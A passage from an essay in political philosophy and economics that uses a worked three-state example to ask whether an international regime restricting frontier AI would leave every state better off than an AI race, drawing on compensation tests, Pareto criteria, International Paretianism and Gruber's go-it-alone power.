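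Payments can also be worth more to the receiver than to the giver, most obviously when the giver is much richer. Suppose, apart from the running example, that a rich state gains 10 from a regime and a poor state loses 20. If each unit the rich state gives up is worth 3 to the poor one, the rich state could repay the whole loss for about 6.7 and keep 3.3. The regime passes the hypothetical test, but if the rich state never pays, the total falls by 10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compensation tests are typically biased towards the rich because they can easily afford to compensate others for what they want, and can keep the money if nobody makes them pay.

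### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that when a change increases the supply of one good and reduces the supply of another, those who gain from it may be able to compensate those who lose, and once it has happened, those who would gain from undoing it may also be able to compensate those who would lose.

Suppose two states, A and B, care about data centres and power stations. In the race, A has two data centres and B has one power station. Under a regime that restricts data centres and shifts investment into energy, A has one data centre and B has two power stations. Each state would most like one of each, because the two work best together. Its second choice is two of the kind it already has, and its last choice is a single facility.

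A loses from the regime and B gains. But B could hand A one of its two power stations. A would then have one of each, which it prefers to the two data centres it had in the race, and B would have one power station, as it did in the race. So the regime passes. Now suppose the regime exists and someone proposes going back to the race. B loses and A gains, but A could hand B one of its two data centres. B would then have one of each, which it prefers to the two power stations it had under the regime, and A would have one data centre, as it did under the regime. So the race passes as well.

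Scitovsky called this kind of result absurd and proposed a double test. A change should pass only if the gainers could compensate the losers and no redistribution of what existed before could do as well for everyone. Neither A nor B would then count as better than the other. William Gorman showed in 1955 that even the double test can rank three or more options inconsistently. Paul Samuelson suggested a stricter condition, that the new situation be better under every possible redistribution. The History of Economic Thought Website notes that this rules out many quite reasonable cases.

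Measuring gains in money doesn't remove the difficulty. Economists often define a person's gain from a change as the most money they could give up afterward and still be as well off as before. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes an example by Boadway in which the sum of these gains is positive both when society moves from one situation to another and when it moves back. Later work showed that this is the usual result when both situations are efficient but have different relative prices.

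No reversal is possible in the three-state example, because it measures everything on one scale and assumes that value passes freely between states. Going back to the race would lose 81.3 in total, and no payment between states could change that. A real regime would be more open to reversals, since it would probably make advanced chips and frontier systems scarcer and other things more plentiful. How often reversals would matter is uncertain. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, argue that they are severely limited in practice and that critics have used them unfairly to discredit cost-benefit analysis. They are more concerned about the cost of actually paying compensation, which many empirical studies suggest can be large.

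### A floor for every state

Another test requires y to be at least some minimum, F, for every state. It resembles the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that only people below a certain threshold have priority. Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that an institution respect basic human rights also sets a kind of minimum, though for how the institution treats people rather than how much value they end up with.

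The mid-sized state has an expected value of 83.3 under the regime, so the regime passes with a floor of 80 and fails with a floor of 85. The example gives no reason to choose one floor over the other. If the floor applied to every possible outcome rather than to expected value, neither the race nor the regime could guarantee it, because a catastrophe leaves every state at 0. The regime would only reduce the chance of falling below the floor from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

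A floor test doesn't count losses that leave a state above the floor. With a floor of 80, a regime would pass even if the leading state dropped from 900 to 81. It would also pass if it left all three states at 81, although each of them would do better in the race. A floor can therefore show that a regime is tolerable, but another test is also needed to show that it beats the race.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formal version, called a sufficientist ranking. It first compares how people fare up to the threshold, giving more weight to those furthest below it, and counts what they have above the threshold only to break a tie. With a threshold of 80, all three states are above it in both the race and the regime, so the total decides and the regime wins. With a threshold of 85, the mid-sized state falls short only under the regime, so the race wins. With a threshold of 100,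 the adopter and the mid-sized state are below it either way. The regime wins again because the adopter's gain of 8 outweighs the mid-sized state's loss of 6.7, unless the weights rise very steeply towards the bottom. Under a strict floor of 100, both the regime and the race would fail.

### Improvement, optimality and a fair division

People often confuse a Pareto improvement with Pareto optimality. A move from one situation to another is a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. A single situation is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no available change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

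A regime can be a Pareto improvement on the race without being Pareto optimal, or the reverse. Suppose a weak safety agreement requires no sacrifice from any state and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent, leaving the three states with 910, 91 and 91. This is a Pareto improvement on the race, but it isn't optimal, because the full regime with a payment of 8 from the leading state to the mid-sized state would give them 972, 98 and 91.3, which is better for all three. Without the payment, the full regime is Pareto optimal if no feasible arrangement produces a higher total than 1,161.3 and value can move freely between states, since helping the mid-sized state would then leave one of the others worse off. But it is not a Pareto improvement on the race, so calling such a regime efficient does not show that it leaves every state better off.

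Hicks noted that, starting from a situation that isn't optimal, the parties can reach several different optima without harming anyone, because they can divide the gain in different ways. In the example, the gain is 81.3. Each of the following divisions leaves every state with at least as much as it would have in the race.

| Division of the gain | Leading state | Adopter | Mid-sized state |
|---|---|---|---|
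| In the race, for comparison | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| The leading state takes everything | 981.3 | 90 | 90 |
| The leading state repays only the mid-sized state's loss | 973.3 | 98 | 90 |
| Each state gains about 7.5 per cent | 967.8 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Each state gains the same amount | 927.1 | 117.1 | 117.1 |

All four divisions pass the party-by-party test and have the same total. If the leading state gives the others only what it must, it keeps 73.3 of the 81.3, or about 90 per cent, while the mid-sized state gives up its frontier programme and ends up exactly as well off as it would have been without the regime. The mid-sized state's government could reasonably call that unfair, but it could not call the regime worse for its people than the race, which is the only complaint the party-by-party test covers. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made a related point against Pareto, that an optimum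 need not be socially satisfactory.

The table below applies each test to the regime as it stands, with no payments between states except where the test counts them.

| Test | Condition for passing | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Party by party, without payments | No state is worse off than in the race | Fails, because the mid-sized state loses 6.7 |
| Party by party, with payments | No state is worse off after the payments that states actually make | Passes only if the mid-sized state receives at least 6.7 and no payer gives up more than it gained |
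| Hypothetical compensation | The gainers could repay the losers and still gain | Passes, although the mid-sized state receives nothing |
| Total, plain | Gains add up to more than losses | Passes by 81.3 |
| Total, weighted | Gains add up to more than losses after weighting | Passes until the mid-sized state's loss counts about 13 times as much as the others' gains |
| Floor | No state falls below a set minimum | Passes with a floor of 80 and fails with a floor of 85 |

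## Better off by whose estimate, and for whom within the state

The verdicts on the three-state example assume that everyone accepts a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in the race and a 2 per cent chance under the regime, but nobody can measure either figure. The leading state might believe both, while the mid-sized state expects secret projects to continue and thinks the regime would cut the risk only to 9 per cent.

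### Whose estimate of the risk counts

Suppose the leading state promises to pay the mid-sized state if no catastrophe happens. The mid-sized state's future under the regime is then worth 85 plus the payment. It does as well as in the race if that sum, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, is 90. If the chance is 98 per cent, the payment has to be about 6.8, slightly more than the average loss of 6.7 because in 2 per cent of cases nobody gets paid. If the chance is 91 per cent, the payment has to be 13.9. Compensating the mid-sized state for the same restriction therefore takes about twice as much money if its estimate is right.

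The disagreement also affects the aggregate test. With a 9 per cent risk under the regime, the three states together have about 1,078, compared with 1,080 in the race, so the regime fails the test. The leading state would still be willing to give up the 13.9, because by its own estimate it would come out far ahead. If the mid-sized state's estimate were correct, the leading state would end up slightly worse off than in the race.

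One way to settle whose estimate counts is to use each state's own view of its benefit. The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach do this for climate treaties in *International Paretianism*, where they define a state's self-interest as what the state perceives it to be, not as an "objective" interest. But they want to know which treaties states will sign, and for that purpose a false belief matters as much as a true one. The party-by-party test depends on whether a state is actually worse off, and a government can be mistaken about that.

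There are still good reasons to listen to the excluded state. Its people know best how much they value income, independence or national prestige. As Bernstein (2015) points out in *Climate Change and Justice*, many people understand their state's interests in terms of religious or cultural values. The leading state is also a poor judge of its own regime, because it appears to owe less when it gives a lower estimate of the remaining risk, and it may keep the supporting evidence secret. If its estimate settled the matter, it would be deciding for itself whether it had harmed others.

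The excluded state has the opposite incentive. It can double its claim by saying 9 per cent instead of 2, whatever it really believes, and a government that denied any risk from AI would ask for the full 15. A government that sincerely but mistakenly trusted the regime too much would accept too little, and the test would then pass a regime that had harmed its people.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome called the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what individuals prefer with what is good overall. He thought preferences should bear on what ought to come about, as they do in a democracy, and individual good should bear on general good. On this view, a state's own estimate of whether it benefits matters mainly to whether others may go ahead without its agreement. Comparative benefit is about how the state fares, so it should be judged by the best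 available evidence about the risk.

An assessor could still let each state decide how much each outcome matters to it, while using one shared set of probabilities for all states. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Philippe Mongin (2015) attributes a similar approach to a group of economists known as the ex post school, and complains that they never explain where the shared probabilities should come from. That gap is serious for AI because the risk under a regime depends on things like how many secret projects the inspectors miss.

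Asking every government for its conclusion would not be enough. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own and put it back. They then say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (none or two) or odd (one). Only someone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, both drew white, so their unanimous answer is wrong even though each reasoned correctly from what they knew. Similarly, two governments might each discover one secret AI project, treat it as an isolated case and report that the regime is working. A panel that saw only their reports would agree with them, but it might not if it also saw their intelligence.

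### Before and after the event

Suppose now that everyone accepts the 10 and 2 per cent figures and the leading state pays the 6.8. The mid-sized state has about 91.8 if no catastrophe happens. Suppose also that the regime only ever removes risk, so that any catastrophe under the regime would have happened in the race as well. There are then three possibilities:

| What would have happened | Probability | Mid-sized state in the race | Mid-sized state under the regime |
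|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe either way | 90% | 100 | 91.8 |
| Catastrophe only in the race | 8% | 0 | 91.8 |
| Catastrophe either way | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The gains and losses cancel out on average, so the bargain is fair before the outcome is known (*ex ante*). But nine times out of ten, the state ends up worse off than it would have been in the race (*ex post*).

Nobody can observe the difference between the top two rows, because a catastrophe that the regime prevents never appears. If the period passes safely, there is a 92 per cent chance that the race would have been safe too. A safe period also does little to show whose estimate was right. Someone who began by thinking the true risk was equally likely to be 2 or 9 per cent would afterwards give the lower figure a probability of only 52 per cent. Later governments of the mid-sized state would see what the restrictions had cost but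 would have to take the benefit on trust.

Similarly, home insurance can be a good purchase even if the house never burns down and the household loses its premiums. If we judged regimes only by how things turned out, we would condemn most sensible precautions. To guarantee that the mid-sized state never ended up worse off than in the race, the leading state would have to pay it the full 15, as if the added safety were worth nothing. That is more than the mid-sized state would need even by its own pessimistic estimate. So the test makes more sense ex ante, although an excluded state, unlike a household buying insurance, may not have chosen the regime.

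### When everyone expects to gain

Under the ex ante Pareto principle, we should choose an option if it has higher expected value for every person than any other option. But people can all expect to gain from an option because they hold conflicting beliefs. Mongin calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want their old way of life to disappear and think the bridge will end it. The rest cherish that way of life and think the bridge will only make things a little more convenient. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree, and they all do. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons contradict each other.

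An AI treaty could win support because each state expects a later decision to go its way. Suppose that a leading state and an excluded state each expect 90 from the race, after allowing for catastrophe. The treaty restricts the excluded state for ten years, and a conference then decides whether to renew the restrictions. Renewal would be worth 100 to the leading state and 70 to the excluded state, while expiry would be worth 70 to the leading state and 100 to the excluded state. If each is 80 per cent sure that the conference will decide in its favour, each expects 94 from the treaty and signs. But the excluded state gains only if the chance of expiry is more than two-thirds, and the leading state gains only if it is less than one-third, so no single probability makes the treaty good for both.

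Spurious unanimity can also favour a race. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Two governments that reject a regime because each expects to win the AI race would be in the same position.

Mongin claims only that a project's spurious popularity doesn't show it is good, not that the project must be bad. His argument also gives no reason to ignore a state that objects. We can therefore consistently require that every state expect to gain by its own estimate while denying that this is enough to justify the regime.

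Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, object to the ex ante Pareto principle even when everyone shares the same beliefs. Two children, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind, and a stranger, Teresa, can give both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second gives one child full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get full sight. The second is worth 0.825 to each child in expectation, so the principle favours it.

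Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. If she knew that Bill would be the unlucky child, she would choose the first medicine for his sake, and if she knew that it would be Adam, she would choose it for Adam's. Since she would choose the first medicine in either case, they argue that she should choose it now, without knowing which child will be unlucky. Someone who simply adds up well-being would not be persuaded, because the second medicine has the higher total in either case.

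A regime could present the same choice. Suppose two mid-sized states each expect 90 from the race, and a regime will license one of them to develop frontier AI and exclude the other. The founders will draw lots after both have signed. The licensed state will end up with 110 and the excluded one with 80, so each expects 95. Everyone gains in expectation, but everyone also knows that one of the two will lose 10. Anybody who would reject the regime on behalf of the loser, whichever state it was, should reject it before the draw. (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that an equal chance may make an unequal result less unfair, which would count in favour of drawing lots over naming the loser in advance.)

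Their argument doesn't extend to the lower risk of catastrophe. It has no force, they write, where everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, and a catastrophe that destroyed everything would strike all states together. We would choose the regime if we knew that the race would end in catastrophe, but we might choose the race, for the mid-sized state's sake, if we knew that it would be safe. Since full information could favor either choice, we can't infer the answer in advance, and the objection doesn't defeat the fair bargain at 6.8.

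Adults might want the gamble that Teresa refuses to take for the children. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that she would not violate the adults' autonomy by refusing, because the medicines are hers. The founders of an AI regime could not give this reply, since they don't own the two states' AI programmes. If both governments understood the gamble and wanted it, they could fairly claim the right to take it.

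### The state or its people

Compensation usually goes to a government, which may not pass it on. Posner and Weisbach point out that a treaty can benefit a state and still make some of its citizens worse off. If a government defines the national interest by the well-being of a few, a treaty that serves that interest may be terrible for many others. They give this as a reason their standard for treaties is not an ethical principle. In *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty*, Lefkowitz reports that Weisbach in 2021 called even the word "Paretianism" a mistake, because what a nation would agree to does not clearly correspond to what makes its people better off.

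A government can also turn down something that would help its people. Posner (2006), in *International Law*, explains that this happens because citizens find it hard to monitor and punish governments that act against their interests. A national AI laboratory might matter a great deal to its owners and the armed forces, while most citizens would be content with foreign systems and glad of the extra safety. If the regime cuts the risk from 10 to 2 per cent, a citizen who loses 2 per cent of what she values under it would still gain overall, while an owner who loses 30 per cent would be worse off.

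It seems natural, then, to apply the test to people rather than states. Bernstein reports that Posner and Weisbach themselves say climate change matters "because it hurts people, not because it hurts countries". She replies that it can hurt people by damaging their institutions. National independence would therefore still count under such a test, to the extent that people value it.

But if the test required that no individual lose, every regime would fail. A cap on frontier AI would cost some engineers and investors in the leading states more than the roughly 8 per cent that the added safety could make up for. An elderly patient might lose years of life if the cap delayed a drug, and she would gain little from lower risk decades from now. The measure of benefit also matters. Kelleher, in *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*, argues that we can guarantee that a climate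 treaty leaves everyone at least as well off only if we measure costs by people's willingness to pay. He sees no realistic way to guarantee this if we count years of healthy life instead. Similarly, money could make up for a treasury's loss from an AI regime, but not for the death of a patient who was waiting for a drug.

A workable test of whether a regime benefits a state's people would have to look at the average citizen, or at large groups, and let some people's gains outweigh others' losses. Anyone who accepts this trade-off within a country but rejects it between countries has to justify the difference. One justification is that a government can tax those who gain and support those who lose, while no world government exists to do the same between countries. This argument is convincing for a state with a working welfare system, but much less so for one that neglects most of its population.

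Future people have no state of their own, although they would live longest with the consequences of either a race or a regime. Hourdequin's *Comments on Gardiner* summarises the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's argument that the fragmented decisions and weak institutions that hamper international action on climate change have parallels between generations. Arguments about feasibility often leave future people out. Budolfson's *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change* describes an influential argument that rules out any regime that makes current citizens of powerful nations worse off. Discounting can have much the same effect. In an example Kelleher takes from Posner and Weisbach's book, a government that discounts at 7 per cent a year would spend only a little over 1 billion dollars now to prevent 1 trillion dollars of damage in a century.

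Counting future people would usually favour the regime, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, but it would also count more heavily against permanent restrictions. Future people are hard to fit into a test that compares how each party fares with and without the regime. Different people would be born under the race than under the regime, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who is never born is worse off for it. States are easier to compare because the same state can exist in either future, which is one advantage of keeping them as the parties.

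### An autocracy whose people are safer

Suppose an autocracy wants frontier AI mainly for surveillance and military power. If there is no catastrophe, its rulers' future and its people's future are each worth 100 in the race, on separate scales. The regime would reduce the rulers' figure to 80, because they would lose power at home and abroad, and the people's to 97, because they would lose some jobs. If catastrophe is worth 0 and its risk is 10 per cent in the race and 2 per cent under the regime, the regime lowers the rulers' expected value from 90 to 78.4 and raises the people's from 90 to about 95.1.

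If the state is the party and its government speaks for it, the regime fails the test unless someone pays the rulers about 11.8. If the rulers say that the regime would cut the risk only to 9 per cent, the required payment rises to 18.9. If the people are the party, the regime passes without any payment, provided that it cuts the risk to about 7 per cent or less. Even then, the people would probably end up 3 worse off than in a race that happened to be safe, and the rulers could truthfully tell them so.

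The people have a better claim than their rulers to be the party that the regime must benefit. The rulers value their power partly because it lets them control others, and a regime does not have to compensate them for losing that control. Paying them might turn the people's gain into a loss. If the rulers spent the money on surveillance that reduced the people's 97 by more than about 5, the people would be worse off than in the race, even though the payment would have satisfied a test based on the government's interests.

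Letting the leading states decide which governments fail to represent their people would be dangerous, since they could dismiss any objection by claiming to know what a foreign population really wants. An elected government's objections are reasonable evidence of what its people value, even when its estimate of the risk is wrong. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar distinction, asking for the continuing consent of democratic states only. For an autocracy, an assessor would have to look beyond the government's statements to how the restrictions would affect people's incomes, safety and freedom.

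## Why joining a regime does not show that a state gains from it

Even a government that represents its people well and judges the risk correctly can sign a treaty that leaves them worse off than an AI race would have. It compares joining the regime with staying outside it, and by the time it must choose, the race may no longer be an option. One influential account of treaties seems to rule out such a loss, because it holds that states join only when they expect to gain.

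### International Paretianism

Posner and Weisbach developed this account for climate change. Under their principle of International Paretianism, a treaty must advance the interests of all the states that join it and make none of them worse off. Bernstein quotes the version in their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice*, which requires all states to believe themselves better off "by their lights". The argument for the principle runs roughly as follows:

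1. States act in their own interests, which they define narrowly, mainly as wealth and security.
2. No world government can force a state to join a treaty.
3. So a state will join only if it expects to be better off.
4. A climate treaty cannot work unless the states that emit most join it.
5. So a climate treaty can work only if all of those states expect to be better off.

Posner and Weisbach conclude that a climate treaty should not try to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. They admit that their principle rules out nearly all the major proposals. Bernstein (2016), in *No Justice in Climate Policy?*, quotes their warning that it would be "a cruel irony" if arguments about justice doomed an agreement and so exposed poor nations to the worst of the harm.

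If the same reasoning held for AI, it would be easy to apply the party-by-party test to a regime's members. The leading states could not force the mid-sized state to join, so they would have to compensate it for its loss of 6.7, and its signature would show that they had.

### Do states ever accept a loss?

Critics can object that governments sometimes accept losses to help foreigners. In the principle's defence, Lefkowitz treats it as a principle of instrumental rationality, about how states can get what they want given that people have extremely limited altruism towards foreigners. He notes that Posner and Weisbach leave open whether some states might, out of fairness, take a smaller share of the gains than they could have bargained for. Those states would still gain, so their generosity would be consistent with the principle.

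Bernstein finds a tension in Posner and Weisbach's position. They argue that all countries have an obligation to join a climate agreement and not to free-ride on other countries' emissions cuts by making none themselves. If governments can act on such an obligation, some might join even at a loss. She also argues that treaty terms have to be justifiable to every state, because a treaty binds its members even when breaking it would serve them better. In her view, terms that all states can accept as just would satisfy International Paretianism better than terms that only maximise total welfare.

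A defender of the principle can reply that "by their lights" already covers whatever a state cares about, including justice. This makes the principle hard to refute but less informative. If a government signs because it wants prestige or cares about foreigners, it is better off by its own lights however much the treaty harms its people. Weisbach himself later granted that a state's gain by its own lights can differ from its people's gain.

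### Paying those who cause the harm

The principle can also require victims to pay. Posner and Weisbach expect that states with less to lose from climate change may demand payments before agreeing to deep cuts, and that some of the money may go from poor countries to rich ones. They would accept this if a treaty depended on it. Budolfson gives the example of Tuvalu, a small Pacific island state, paying the United States to reduce its emissions, and calls this massively unjust. The philosopher John Broome, who also looks for a climate policy that requires no sacrifice from anyone, acknowledges this about his own proposal: "Receivers in effect bribe emitters not to harm them."

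Broome would put the cost on future generations instead. A World Climate Bank would issue bonds to pay for green investment and compensate people who lose from a carbon price. Bernstein notes that this would compensate even the owners of coal, oil and gas.

An AI treaty could produce similar payments. Suppose that a complete halt would reduce the value of the leading state's future without a catastrophe from 1,000 to 850, and cut the risk of catastrophe to 2 per cent. The state's expected value would then be 833, compared with 900 in the race, so it would want at least 67 to agree. An adopter gains 8 from the added safety. Nine adopters could therefore pay the 67 between them and each keep about half a point, but they would be paying the state that builds the dangerous systems to stop putting them at risk.

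Lefkowitz replies that such a treaty may still leave the world less unjust than no treaty would. He answers the objection that poor states would refuse such terms by pointing out that they have signed unfair treaties before, such as CAFTA, a trade agreement between the United States and several Central American countries. He cites research by Garcia indicating that CAFTA ignored or worsened the United States' unjust treatment of some of these countries, yet they all agreed to it. He also recognises that poor states might eventually refuse. If rich states reject any treaty that requires them to make sacrifices and poor states reject any treaty that does not, no treaty that satisfies the principle is possible.

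Budolfson also has an economic objection. In William Nordhaus's RICE model, a single worldwide carbon tax set at the optimal level leaves every region with lower output until nearly 2100 than it would have with no policy. No payments between today's countries could make all of them better off, because there is no gain to share until later. This objection has less force for AI. If a catastrophe could happen within a few decades, the people who bear the restrictions also get much of the added safety, and in the three-state example there is a gain of 81.3 to divide.

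### How other states can change what is feasible

Budolfson's main criticism, which applies directly to AI, is that the reasoning behind the principle is invalid because which actions serve a state's interests depends partly on what other states do. He imagines a climate treaty whose members tax imports from countries that don't comply. If complying would cost a country 5 and the tariffs would cost it 8, a purely self-interested government would comply. The country would then be 5 worse off than if the treaty had never existed.

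The third step of the argument is therefore ambiguous. A state joins if it expects to be better off inside the treaty than outside it. It may still expect to be worse off than it would be with no treaty at all, and the party-by-party test depends on the comparison with no treaty.

Budolfson doubts that simple tariff threats would work, since everyone knows the targets would retaliate. He would combine them with an emissions limit that tightened every year, however many states had signed, but started so loosely that joining cost nothing in the short run. Members would also have the right to tax imports from states that broke the rules. He thinks rich countries might eventually find it in their interest to make cuts so deep that they would have preferred no treaty. Steele (2021), in *Pareto improvements and Feasible Climate Solutions*, also challenges Posner and Weisbach's assumptions about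 feasibility and about how climate cooperation could make every state better off.

A threat to withhold advanced chips or models from states outside an AI regime would be more credible than a threat of tariffs. The leading states would lose some sales by carrying it out, but they would want to keep dangerous capabilities from uninspected states anyway. Excluded states could retaliate, for instance by withholding minerals, but few could do it alone.

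The difference between the two comparisons matters less for climate treaties. If other countries cut their emissions, a country that stays out shares the benefit and pays nothing, so it is usually better off than with no treaty unless the others punish it. A country that gives up this free ride to join therefore probably gains on both comparisons.

### States that never join

Posner and Weisbach's principle protects only the states that join. This limit makes sense if the aim is to find treaties that can come into force, because a state whose membership isn't needed can't block a treaty by objecting to it. Steele leaves out the limit when she describes the principle. She writes that agreements should not make any state worse off, which is closer to the party-by-party test.

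The two versions can give opposite results for a restrictive AI regime. Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement that raises the expected value of each from 900 to 980, and they refuse to sell advanced chips to anyone else. The mid-sized state isn't a party, and its expected value falls from 90 to 75. The agreement satisfies International Paretianism because both members gain, but it fails the party-by-party test, which covers every affected state. A treaty could even be feasible because it excludes the states that would have objected.

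### Go-it-alone power

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber (1999) argued in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* that some states may rationally join a regime without being coerced, even though they fully expect an absolute loss compared with their situation before cooperation. He was attacking the view that voluntary cooperation benefits at least the states that take part. He associated this view above all with Robert Keohane, who later helped to formulate the criterion of comparative benefit.

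A group of states has what Lloyd Gruber called "go-it-alone power" if it can set up an institution and gain from it whether or not other states join. Once the group goes ahead, the others can't return to the old situation and must either join or stay out. If both options leave them worse off than before, but staying out is worse, they join even though they lose.

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber applies the same explanation to why the losers don't withdraw. Many of the states that benefit would still benefit if the losers left, so leaving would not bring back the old situation.

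The leading states in an AI regime could well have go-it-alone power. Suppose the mid-sized state refused to join and its secret projects raised the risk under the regime from 2 to 4 per cent. The leading state would still have 960, compared with 900 in the race. It would prefer the race only if the risk rose above 10 per cent, so the mid-sized state cannot stop the regime by refusing. A group of holdouts that could supply one another with advanced chips might raise the risk that far.

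### NAFTA and European money

Gruber's main cases are European monetary unification and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect between Canada, Mexico and the United States in 1994. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) claims that the Mexican and Canadian governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" NAFTA, but joined without being bullied into it because they did not want to be left behind.

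Canada's case fits this account fairly well. The United States and Canada signed a bilateral trade deal in the late 1980s, and Mexico then asked for one of its own. Condon (2018), in *From NAFTA to USMCA*, writes that Canada proposed a three-way agreement because it feared that Mexico might get a better deal and that investment would concentrate in the United States as the hub. Cameron, in *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, attributes Canada's reluctance partly to its politicians, who expected neither substantial economic benefits nor more political influence. But Canada already had preferential access to the American market, so part of what it stood to lose was an advantage from an earlier agreement. Losing that advantage would not necessarily have left it worse off than with no cooperation at all.

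Mexico is harder to fit to Gruber's theory. Cameron writes that it sought economic benefits from NAFTA. According to a 2016 Brookings book on the agreement, Mexico's government wanted to lock in ambitious market reforms and was willing to give up the special treatment that developing countries usually receive in trade talks. A government with such aims may have wanted the treaty for its own sake. But the same book presents Mexico's request as a response to the deal between Canada and the United States, as Gruber's theory predicts. The request alone doesn't show whether Mexico would have preferred a North America with no trade agreements. The results don't settle this either, because Mexico's 1994 currency crisis and the rise of Chinese exports make NAFTA's effect hard to isolate.

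From 1979, the European Monetary System limited how far members' currencies could move against one another, and it eventually led to a single currency run by the European Central Bank. If the largest economies tie their currencies together, a government outside may worry that investors will trust its currency less, and so join a system it would rather nobody had created. But staying out can be tolerable, as it was for Britain, which left the system's exchange-rate mechanism in 1992 and never adopted the euro.

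Cafruny (2001), in a review of Gruber's *Ruling the World*, reports the book's central charge that the two dominant theories of international relations wrongly tend to assume that cooperation benefits every party. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insights into why states join international institutions even when concern about the balance of power would suggest that they shouldn't. But he rejects Gruber's explanations of why states do less balancing (joining forces against a stronger power) and why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

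In AI, balancing would change what excluded states can expect if they refuse to join. If several of them pooled their computing power, as President Macron has suggested, staying out might harm each of them much less.

### One state and two comparisons

The race is worth 90 to the mid-sized state, and being inside the regime is worth 83.3. Suppose that staying outside would be worth only 75, because the leading states would sell it no advanced chips and give it only limited access to their models. (It would still share the lower risk of catastrophe, so its future would be worth about 76.5 if no catastrophe happened.) The state joins because 83.3 is more than 75, but it is still 6.7 worse off than in the race.

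Posner and Weisbach would be right that the state expects to do better by signing, because it gains 8.3 by being inside the regime rather than outside it. Gruber would also be right that the regime has made the state worse off, because it does 6.7 worse inside the regime than in the race.

If the state joins whenever the regime offers at least as much as staying out, its outside option determines how much the founders have to offer. The table below holds the value of the race at 90 and the value of membership before any payment at 83.3.

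| Value outside the regime | Does the state join without payment? | Smallest payment that makes it join | Change from the race after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Yes | None | −6.7 |
| 85 | No | 1.7 | −5 |
| 90 | No | 6.7 | 0 |
| 98 | No | 14.7 | +8 |

In the last row, a state that stays out keeps its whole programme and still enjoys the added safety, as a free rider does under a climate treaty. The founders have to offer such a state a lot to join, so its signature is good evidence that it gains. In the first row, the state would join even if the founders charged it a fee of 8.3, which would leave it 15 worse off than in the race. The founders can therefore get more signatures either by improving the terms for members, for instance by sharing the benefits of AI, or by making non-members worse off.

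Once the regime exists, the state's feasible alternative to joining is 75, but only because the regime lowered it from 90. If membership counted as a benefit because it is better than 75, any institution could provide a comparative benefit by making life outside it bad enough. Buchanan and Keohane's comparison with having no institution doesn't allow this, because without the regime the state would have 90.

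### What a signature can prove

If a government understands the terms and nobody is deceiving it, its signature shows that it prefers joining the regime to staying out. The signature shows that the government expects to do better under the regime than in the AI race only if refusing would leave the state at least as well off as in the race. Whether it would depends largely on how the regime comes into force.

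If an AI treaty took effect only after every state had ratified it, refusing would keep the race going, and each signature would be evidence that the signer gains. But any state could then block the treaty to demand more from the others. Budolfson warns that a country may reject a payment that would make it better off in the hope of a bigger one, and that a coalition may later threaten to leave for the same reason. The mid-sized state needs only 6.7, but it could hold out for almost 80 from the leading state, and the talks might collapse before anyone knew whether it was bluffing.

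For the same reason, a state's refusal to join doesn't prove that the regime would harm it. A state that could get 98 as a free rider would turn down membership worth 95, even though membership would leave it 5 better off than the race.

Bernstein argues that treaty terms are not fit to create binding obligations if a state would accept them only under pressure or without relevant information. On her view, if the leading states obtained the mid-sized state's signature by cutting off its chips, that signature might not give it much reason to comply. Buchanan and Keohane list the consent of democratic states separately from comparative benefit, so even a freely given signature would not settle whether the state benefits.

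An assessor would learn more from what governments wanted before the leading states committed themselves, when there might still have been no regime. The Canadian politicians' low expectations of NAFTA are evidence of this kind, although a government that hopes for compensation may exaggerate its reluctance.

Staying in a regime is even weaker evidence that a state gains from it than joining was. After ten years, the mid-sized state might have dismantled its laboratory and lost its researchers to foreign firms. If its outside option had fallen from 75 to 65 as a result, the leading states could cut its payoff from 83.3 to just above 65 and it would still have no reason to leave.

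## Whether gains to humanity can outweigh one state's loss

Since a state's signature doesn't prove that it gains from a regime, the founders may have to admit that some excluded states would have done better in the race. They can still argue that the benefit to everyone else outweighs those states' loss.

### The argument from catastrophic stakes

The case for putting humanity's total first usually starts from the number of people a catastrophe could kill. In a simple form it runs:

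1. The regime would lower the chance of human extinction by at least 0.1 percentage points compared with the race.
2. About 8 billion people are alive, so that reduction prevents about 8 million deaths on average.
3. Preventing 8 million expected deaths matters more than slower development in some states.
4. If a regime's gains matter more than its losses, it is justified, whoever bears the losses.
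5. So the regime is justified.

The regime saves 8 million people on average, because it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Supporters of the party-by-party test can accept all this and still reject the fourth premise.

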